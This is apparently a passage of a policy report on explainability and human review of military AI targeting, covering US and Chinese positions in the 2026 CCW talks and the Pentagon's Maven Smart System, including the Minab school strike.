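The American delegate said the clause on explainability raised "serious concerns" and argued that "there should not be an abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because no such rule exists in international humanitarian law (the law of war). As a compromise, the delegation proposed that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. States would do this by testing the weapon's reliability, including in simulations. A recognizer that performed well in tests could satisfy this wording even if it produced no explanations for its labels.

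Ireland's delegate replied that existing law is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the convention's protocol on mines contains engineering requirements not found in the general law of war. This is a good answer to the claim that a CCW text can only restate existing law, but it does not show that explainability belongs in such a text. It shifts the question from whether the law already requires explanations to whether they would reduce unlawful attacks.

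The American objection to recommending explainability and traceability to other countries, even in non-binding language, is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's rules for its own programs. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon technologies and data sources to be "explainable by relevant personnel", and one of the 2020 principles is that military AI must be traceable.

One reason may be that the Pentagon can interpret, waive or rewrite its own directive, which President Trump had ordered it to update three months earlier. If the same words appeared in an international text, other governments could interpret them more strictly and cite them after an American strike. The delegation did not give this reason, and its stated objections were legal.

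The United States has also long preferred human "judgment" to human "control" as the standard. In a 2018 working paper submitted to the group, it argued that control does not guarantee judgment. It gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the weapon recommends, and so exercises little if any judgment. This example describes automation bias, and it could equally well support a requirement that operators be able to check the weapon's recommendations.

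At the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. "Good faith" describes a person's honesty, and an officer can honestly approve a wrong label. "Care" could require some checking, but how much an officer can check depends on what the system shows.

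The delegation was more accommodating on automation bias. It agreed that states should take measures to mitigate the bias where it may increase the risk of harm to civilians, but called it "fundamentally a challenge for personnel" and wanted to move the topic to the section on responsibility. This is consistent with American policy's emphasis on training. But the experiments on explanations show that the display can also affect how likely people are to accept wrong advice, so the problem is partly one for designers and buyers.

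American opposition to new rules hardened in the six months before the September 2026 session, according to a senior diplomat quoted by Le Poidevin, a Reuters reporter. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines than to a binding treaty, and two diplomats said it had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft.

### The Chinese position

In brief remarks on the clause on September 2, China's delegate asked the group to delete "predictable, explainable, and traceable". The delegate cited respect for countries' sovereign jurisdiction, their different national circumstances and military contexts, and the need to avoid interfering too much in their domestic affairs. The request seems to have concerned only the second part of the clause, so the requirement that a weapon's targeting functions work predictably and reliably might have stayed in.

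The transcript is unofficial and records an interpreter's English, but the statement came from an official delegation, so it is better evidence of Chinese government policy than an engineer's journal article. It shows what Beijing would not accept in an international text, but not whether the PLA wants explainable weapons. A government could require explainability from its own suppliers and still refuse to discuss it with rivals. Chinese military engineers have called poor explainability a major bottleneck, and the delegate's statement does not contradict them.

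The sovereignty argument would be stronger against a binding rule with inspections. Paragraph 40 only recommended what states "should" do, and each state would have applied the measures under discussion (testing, training and the four properties) to its own weapons. China also joined Russia, the United States, Turkey and Israel in asking to replace "must" with "should" in other paragraphs, including one on legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires China to carry out such reviews, but the United States has not ratified the protocol.

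China's earlier diplomatic papers focus on whether people can stop a weapon. Its 2018 position paper listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, and a 2022 working paper used the same list to describe a category of "unacceptable" weapons:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control throughout a task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
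- They learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the category is extremely narrow. Few armed forces would want a weapon that they could not switch off and that attacked indiscriminately. A drone that automatically fired at everything the recognizer labeled a launcher would fall outside the category if its owner could recall it. In April 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under such a narrow definition, that ban would require China to give up very little.

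The 2022 paper describes "acceptable" weapons as ones that may be highly autonomous but always remain under human control. People must be able to suspend these weapons at any time and must use them in compliance with the law of war. A 2021 position paper on military AI more generally also called for human control and for safer, more reliable and more controllable technology. Bresnick found similar worries about losing control of AI in Chinese journal articles. None of the 2022 paper's criteria for acceptable or unacceptable weapons concerns whether a person can learn why a weapon chose a target.

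China has been more willing to endorse explainability in general statements about AI than in the weapons talks. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal from October 2023, called on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. Less than three years later, China's delegate asked to remove three of these ideas from a text about weapons. The two positions are compatible, since the initiative is a political statement without rules for particular weapons, but the contrast suggests that China objected more to applying the terms to weapons than to the terms themselves.

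### What the final report kept

The group adopted its report on the night of September 4. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. Omitting design and development matters for procurement because explainability is expensive to add to a finished system.

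Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to "certain states, including Russia and the United States". On September 2, China made the most direct request to delete this clause, so an account that names only Russia and the United States is incomplete. Under the consensus rule, an objection from any one of these countries would have been enough, but much of the final bargaining took place in closed meetings, and the public record does not show whose objection was decisive.

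The report did keep a general requirement about understanding. Later in September, the chair, In den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting for the convention's Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a range of measures to reduce risk, all based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The American delegation had proposed similar wording on September 2. A state could plausibly meet this requirement with test results and a training course.

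At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. China's delegate welcomed the report. Turkey had already put on record its understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require anyone to share source code or training data. This is only Turkey's reading, but it shows how little a supplier of military AI would have to change because of the report.

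### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members meet every few years to review it and decide on future work. In a resolution, the UN General Assembly had called on them to complete the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". By the end of the September session, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, according to Human Rights Watch. Those 70 were a majority of the members, but the convention's consensus rule meant that a majority alone could not start negotiations.

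*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal for a treaty weakened during the conference in Geneva. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By late Friday, the "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected those words too. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

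The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be legally binding, Jurist reports. The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". Løvold, who favors a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because either can still veto binding rules.

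China's part in the decision is less clear, and neither Løvold nor Jurist describes it. At the preparatory meeting in September, China's delegate had asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus. The adopted mandate fits that description, but so would almost any mandate the conference could have adopted. With Russia openly refusing to negotiate, China may have had little need to state a position.

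States that want the explainability clause can propose it again in 2027, but they will start from a set of elements that omits it, and the states that objected in September can object again.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments have also discussed military AI in forums that cover more than autonomous weapons. Declarations from these forums can apply to decision-support systems, including the launcher recognizer, but they are not legally binding.

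In February 2023 the US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should make the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind military AI transparent to their own defense personnel and open to audit by them. They should also train the people who use or approve these systems to understand the systems' limits and resist automation bias. These provisions largely repeat the American principle called "traceable" and are closer to traceability than to explainability. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China had not.

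The Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. The blueprint went further on explanation than the Pentagon's directive does by stating that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI. Two years later, an American delegation in Geneva objected to a similar idea.

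Neither country signed the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries did, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). China had taken the same position in Seoul, but the United States reversed its earlier one. The United States also reversed its position in the General Assembly, where it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation objected that the 2025 resolution risked leading to global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

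That resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026 whose topics included AI tools for targeting and decision-making. The United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Few other UN meetings have clearly covered software like the launcher recognizer, so the American withdrawal affects decision support at least as much as autonomous weapons.

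### Would these positions bind either country's purchases?

If the Pentagon and the PLA each bought the launcher recognizer as software for a command post, the September report would not apply, because an officer would still approve the targets. If each instead bought a drone that could attack launchers on its own, the report would apply but would not be legally binding. Neither government's position in the talks would entitle an officer to know why the system labeled an object a launcher.

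In the United States, the binding requirements for such a drone would come from domestic rules. A program office has to follow Directive 3000.09 whatever diplomats say in Geneva, and the directive requires more auditing and explanation than the UN report does. The American position in Geneva could still influence later versions of the directive. Officials who have argued that the law contains no duty to understand a weapon have little reason to add one when they revise the directive, though they could keep the existing clause.

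China has no public counterpart to that directive, so its diplomatic papers are among the few official statements of what it considers an acceptable weapon. A PLA buyer could turn some of their criteria into contract terms, for example by requiring that an operator be able to suspend the drone within two seconds. But the papers are addressed to other governments, and the PLA's published purchase notices are not known to cite them. China's duty to review new weapons under Article 36 has more legal force than these papers. A reviewer might ask why the recognizer mislabels trucks, but the article does not prescribe a review method, and states do not have to publish the results.

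A future CCW protocol could affect purchases directly, but it would bind each country only if that country consented to it. Both joined the amended protocol on mines, which requires anti-personnel mines to produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that from 8 grams of iron. An army that buys mines can write this figure into a contract, and a tester can check it with a detector. A protocol that only called for "explainable" weapons would not give buyers or testers a comparable standard to measure against.

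## Have the requirements held back deployment or helped to justify it?

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, has spread to every US combatant command, and no publicly known rule limits its use based on how well officers can check its output. Soldiers have switched off its algorithms when accuracy fell, which suggests users can limit their use of a system without being told to. But people involved in the military's review of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, say Maven recommended the site and some officers trusted its recommendations too much. China has no comparable record of using AI targeting software in combat, so nearly all the evidence on whether requirements restrain deployment or mainly justify it comes from the United States.

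### The argument that standards legitimize deployment

Critics argue that vague standards, with programs largely judging their own compliance, reassure legislators, vendors and allies while the military continues to field AI. They add that a person who quickly approves machine recommendations exercises little judgment but gives the public someone to hold accountable. The scholars whose work supports this view make narrower arguments, mostly about human control rather than explanation clauses in contracts.

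Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) that working within an AI targeting system weakens people's capacity to act as moral agents. The system sets the pace and determines what appears as a target, and operators adapt to it. A rule that keeps a person in the process may therefore give that person mostly nominal control. If Schwarz is right, an explanation on the screen may help little, because it comes from the same system that shapes how the operator thinks.

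In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman writes about Project Maven and distinguishes accuracy in hitting a target from accuracy in deciding who is a legitimate target. Better image recognition can label trucks and people more accurately without establishing whether they belong to the enemy, so claims about accuracy may make a campaign look more discriminating than it is.

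Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defense systems, including the Patriot, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). They found that operators often did not understand how the system worked, lacked a clear picture of the situation or had too little time to deliberate. They argue that decades of using such systems have made a minimal human role seem normal, with little public debate about whether it should be. In their account, military practice does more than any official standard to legitimize this reduced role.

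Two later works apply similar concerns to software that only makes recommendations. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Anna Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang argue that giving a person a formal role in a decision does not guarantee that they can critically assess the machine's output. They also see possible benefits in such systems and call for better conditions for human judgment rather than a general ban. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025) that the speed and scale that make the software attractive can displace the human reasoning those precautions require.

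### The reply from officials and engineers

Former Pentagon officials and some engineers reply that outsiders overlook restraint that produces no visible refusal. Developers who expect a demanding test fix faults before it, so a review can change a design without rejecting it. Commanders also have reasons of their own to reject software they cannot rely on, because a false target wastes missiles and may expose their troops.

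Maven's early history supports the point about users. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a history of the program. When the first algorithms reached an American base in Somalia, the boxes they drew on drone video flickered on and off because the software assessed each frame separately. The software also marked far too many objects. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using it.

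The program then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark an object with a box or with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on a person's shoulder. Skeptics began to change their minds after an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. The display changes helped people check the machine's output, and they came from users' complaints, before the Pentagon had adopted its AI principles.

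Later users behaved similarly. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes interviews with members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Operators disabled algorithms when they noticed a loss of accuracy. In one case, soldiers worked with developers to improve performance after seeing it drop as the weather changed.

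These episodes are good evidence that troops do not accept whatever a vendor gives them. They are weaker evidence for the value of the requirements, since nobody reports that a policy prompted the soldiers to act or that the algorithms' lack of explanations was the problem. The faults, such as flickering boxes, were also easy to see, whereas an analyst could more easily miss a steady box around the wrong building.

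Manson's account also gives evidence that policy did not shape the design from the start. The program's first chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, would tell staff not to break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy. Most US requirements on understanding AI are policy rather than law, so they would have had limited force in his office.

### What evidence would separate the two views

Both sides can explain a lack of public refusals. They differ more in what they predict will happen inside a program and after a mistake.

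| Evidence | If the requirements constrain deployment | If they mainly justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Design records | Developers changed a version because operators could not check its output | Developers made changes only for speed, cost or accuracy |
| Planted false targets | Reviewers reject most of them, even at wartime speed | Reviewers approve many of them |
| Time for review | Strikes slow down when staff cannot meet a minimum | The time per target shrinks as lists grow |
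| Response to a serious mistake | Officials limit use until they understand the cause | Use expands while the inquiry continues |

A rejection rate alone would be weak evidence of careful review. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers reject 40. If 35 of those 40 are wrong, the reviewers are exercising real judgment. If they had picked 40 at random to look careful, they would have caught about two of the mistakes. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing which targets were wrong. The organizers of an exercise know this in advance, but in a war it may take months to establish.

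The evidence would also need to separate the effect of explainability requirements from that of other safeguards. An independent test might keep a poor recognition system out of service, but that would not show that a requirement for explanations had held back deployment.

### What Maven shows an operator

Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System, the software platform that most of the program's users see. The platform puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and now uses considerably more.

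When a computer-vision model detects a possible target in an image, a yellow box appears around it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects the target, sees which forces could strike it, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program.

An officer can check the reasons for that ranking fairly easily. If the software puts a jet first because it is eight minutes away, the officer can see the figure and still prefer a slower aircraft with a smaller bomb. For the yellow box, CSIS says that people validate the labels, but it does not mention the system showing a reason for a label, an estimate of uncertainty or the age of the record behind it. Much about the system is secret, so it may have such features. Going by public descriptions, though, Maven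 offers clearer grounds for choosing how to strike than for deciding whether the object is a lawful target.

Other parts of the system use language models, until now Anthropic's Claude. They can search and summarize documents, answer questions about the battlefield and look for patterns in thousands of detections. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. In *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026), an official said the military might have generative AI rank targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the results.

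A model's rankings are harder to vet than its labels. An officer can check a label by looking at the image, but to judge whether a radar station should rank third or thirtieth, the officer needs to know what the model compared it with.

Maven's designers have reduced people's role in decisions. Manson told Hendrix that the developers identified six points in their decision cycle that involved a person. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike. Manson's reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so the current division of work may differ.

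The software could also improve checking, because an officer who once had to walk between terminals to compare a radar track with a photograph can now see both on one screen. But *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) warns that officers may check less if they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". It adds that militaries generally lack tools to warn operators when an AI output is likely to be wrong.

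The checks matter because Maven has been less accurate than human analysts. Air Force Times cites a 2024 report in which it was right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the analysts. The software has probably improved a good deal since then.

### How the Pentagon bought and expanded it

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over the main user interface. The Government Accountability Office found that Maven began without well-defined requirements, which Probasco describes as a strength. The 18th Airborne Corps set goals for each 90-day cycle of development and testing instead of fixing detailed requirements in advance, and often had several vendors attempt the same task. About 70 percent of the funding came through an Army research announcement, a flexible contract meant for experimental work.

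This method gave operators real influence. Engineers worked beside soldiers during exercises, and the program hired a separate company to test the software continuously. A vendor whose algorithm annoyed its users could lose its place in the program within months. If soldiers had asked for an explanation feature, the program could have added one this way without a formal requirement.

The goals, however, concerned the efficiency of targeting. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later Central Command, judged the developers on this rather than on technical milestones. In the best-known result, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision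 would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

CSIS's account of the same results states that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence covers staffing and speed, but not how many false targets reviewers caught or missed. The legitimation argument would lead one to expect such a claim, although the claim could still be true.

The system then grew quickly. In May 2025 it reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion. NATO bought a version the same year, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users by spring 2026, but that estimate is based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

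On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) quotes the memo as promising "stable funding and resourcing". For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for coordinating attacks.

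The memo came nine days after the strike on the school in Minab, while the military was still investigating. The timing fits the prediction that use expands during an inquiry, although officials had no doubt planned the change earlier and the investigation had not established what part Maven played. Formal status could also restrain use over time, because an established program usually has written requirements and a test plan. The Pentagon could use these to require that operators catch a stated share of false targets. The reported passages of the memo cover funding and integration and do not mention such a test.

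### Strikes before the war with Iran

The military used Maven's algorithms in combat long before most of the public knew about it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters from the compound that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

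The algorithm seems to have correctly detected a vehicle. Whether the men inside were fighters was a separate question, as in Suchman's distinction between the two kinds of accuracy. A heatmap of the vehicle's outline would have accurately shown the commander the reason for the label, but it would not have helped the commander decide whether to attack.

Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased afterward, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This undercuts claims that AI had already made targeting safer, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the algorithms, and President Trump had loosened the rules for attacks in Somalia earlier in 2017, which would probably have raised civilian harm with or without AI.

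A later case raises doubts about traceability. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports on Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed during American airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024. Weeks later, a senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for the strikes. Central Command later said it "did not know", apparently referring to AI's role in the strike that killed al-Rawi.

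Some people told Manson that Maven should make such questions easier to answer, because it tags every piece of data and lets investigators follow each step. If so, Central Command's answer could mean that its records were incomplete, that nobody searched them or that the strike relied on other tools. None of these would satisfy the Pentagon's principle that AI be traceable. The tags help an investigation only if someone checks them and the military tells outsiders what they show.

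### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. Klare reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day. Senior officials said the military relied on Maven to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react.

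Spread evenly over the first day, 1,000 strikes would mean one every 86 seconds. Officers may have had longer than that to review each target, because many people can review targets at once and the military had chosen many of the sites long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades and scrutinized by military lawyers. Human reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

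Experts cited in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* nonetheless call the human role a rubber stamp. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". The military has not published how many recommendations reviewers rejected or how long they spent on each, so the criticism is plausible but unproven for the campaign as a whole.

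Speed may also have distracted leaders from asking whether the strikes were helping to end the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) that the military mainly uses targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the pace of strikes with victory. Nine months into the war, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. A commander could have had a perfectly clear explanation of why a building was a military target and still not known whether destroying it would help end the war.

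### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts are higher. The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. By the time of the attack, a wall separated the two, and the school had its own website.

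The first accounts blamed people. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti reported that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and argued that AI would probably not have made this error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected.

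EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a later Bloomberg investigation that attributes a larger role to the software. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that it was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

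These accounts are mostly compatible. People left a false record in a database, software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people failed to question it. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the review than the former officials who spoke in March, but they are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. It is unknown whether officers would have struck the site without Maven, because the site may already have been on the older list of fixed targets.

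Formal review procedures existed. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, intelligence officers are expected to check older targeting data against newer imagery. If reviewers had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their role. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

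An explanation of Maven's recommendation might not have saved the school. An explanation that gave the true reason could have read "military records list this site as a Revolutionary Guard facility", and a reviewer in a hurry might have found it convincing. A more useful display would have shown when someone last verified the record, a recent photograph beside an old one, and the 2019 note. Such a display depends more on connected databases and current data than on an interpretable model.

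The Minab case weakens the argument that commanders reject tools they cannot rely on. Soldiers in Somalia and at the 18th Airborne Corps rejected algorithms they had seen fail. At Minab, the recommendation matched the official record, so nothing on the screen would have looked wrong. Users can withdraw their trust only if they can notice a mistake, so a requirement for checkable evidence would add most to their own caution in cases like Minab.

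The aftermath partly supports the legitimation argument. Official assurances did not satisfy many legislators. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon on March 12 to ask about Maven's role, and that lawmakers demanded the release of the probe's findings in July. Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. But their doubts did not visibly slow the software's use, and Maven gained its permanent budget status in the meantime.

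Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the later delay was needed to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, but Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the November elections. Whatever the reason, the program office and future buyers went through much of the war without a public account of which safeguard had failed.

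### Doctrine and the final decision

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the military's classified targeting doctrine now gives AI a larger role. Doctrine sets out how staffs do their work, so the change could affect daily practice more than a broad ethical principle does. The new doctrine might let software take over steps that people used to perform, or add checks on its output. Because the text is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it sets a minimum time for review or requires officers to see the evidence behind a recommendation.

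Officials have answered concerns about AI mainly by saying that a person makes the final decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth has said that AI does not make lethal decisions. Cooper wrote in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision in the Minab strike.

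All three statements may be accurate. If Petraeus is right, the attack on the school went ahead with a person's approval. Hegseth's statement addresses the fear that a machine might fire on its own, but not the concern that a person might approve a strike without enough information to refuse it. The legitimation argument is most persuasive here, because an assurance about who decides can end a discussion before anyone asks how well that person could judge the strike.

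The argument applies less well to explainability itself. Hegseth, Cooper and Petraeus did not defend Maven by saying its outputs were explainable. Public justifications appear to rely mostly on the claim that humans make the decisions, while the Pentagon's provisions on explanation are too obscure to reassure many people outside the defense world. Those provisions may matter more to vendors and allied militaries, but there is little public evidence of that.

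### What China's record allows

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, long before it had AI targeting software, and no public record shows how its officers treat machine recommendations in combat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who survey decision-support systems in several countries, describe American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems as adopted but refer only to China's "experimentation". Chinese accounts of the battalion command assistant, for example, report results from a simulated landing rather than operations.

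American officers sometimes make stronger claims. Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose, quotes retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman as saying that China and other adversaries aim to replace humans with AI, for example with weapons that fire automatically when they detect movement. This is his view of a rival's intentions, and Schogol identifies no Chinese system that works this way. PLA Daily's articles on the commander's final authority suggest the opposite, but they provide just as little evidence of practice.

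Chinese reports that officers and software worked well together in a drill deserve caution, because the Central Military Commission has warned against fabricated training results. A unit may also rehearse an exercise in advance, so officers already know which of the software's recommendations to accept.

This makes the comparison lopsided. Journalists, members of Congress and UN investigators have exposed several American failures, sometimes years later. Similar mistakes in a Chinese exercise would probably not become public, so the lack of known Chinese failures is not evidence that the PLA's software is safer or its officers more careful. Maven's record also doesn't show what the PLA would do in a war, because PLA officers work under different rules and have different reasons to fear blame.

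Exercises with planted false targets could partly fill this gap, but neither military appears to have published how many false targets its officers let through. The published results of the American Scarlet Dragon exercises cover staff numbers and speed, and the accounts of the Chinese command assistant cover speed and the recall of information.
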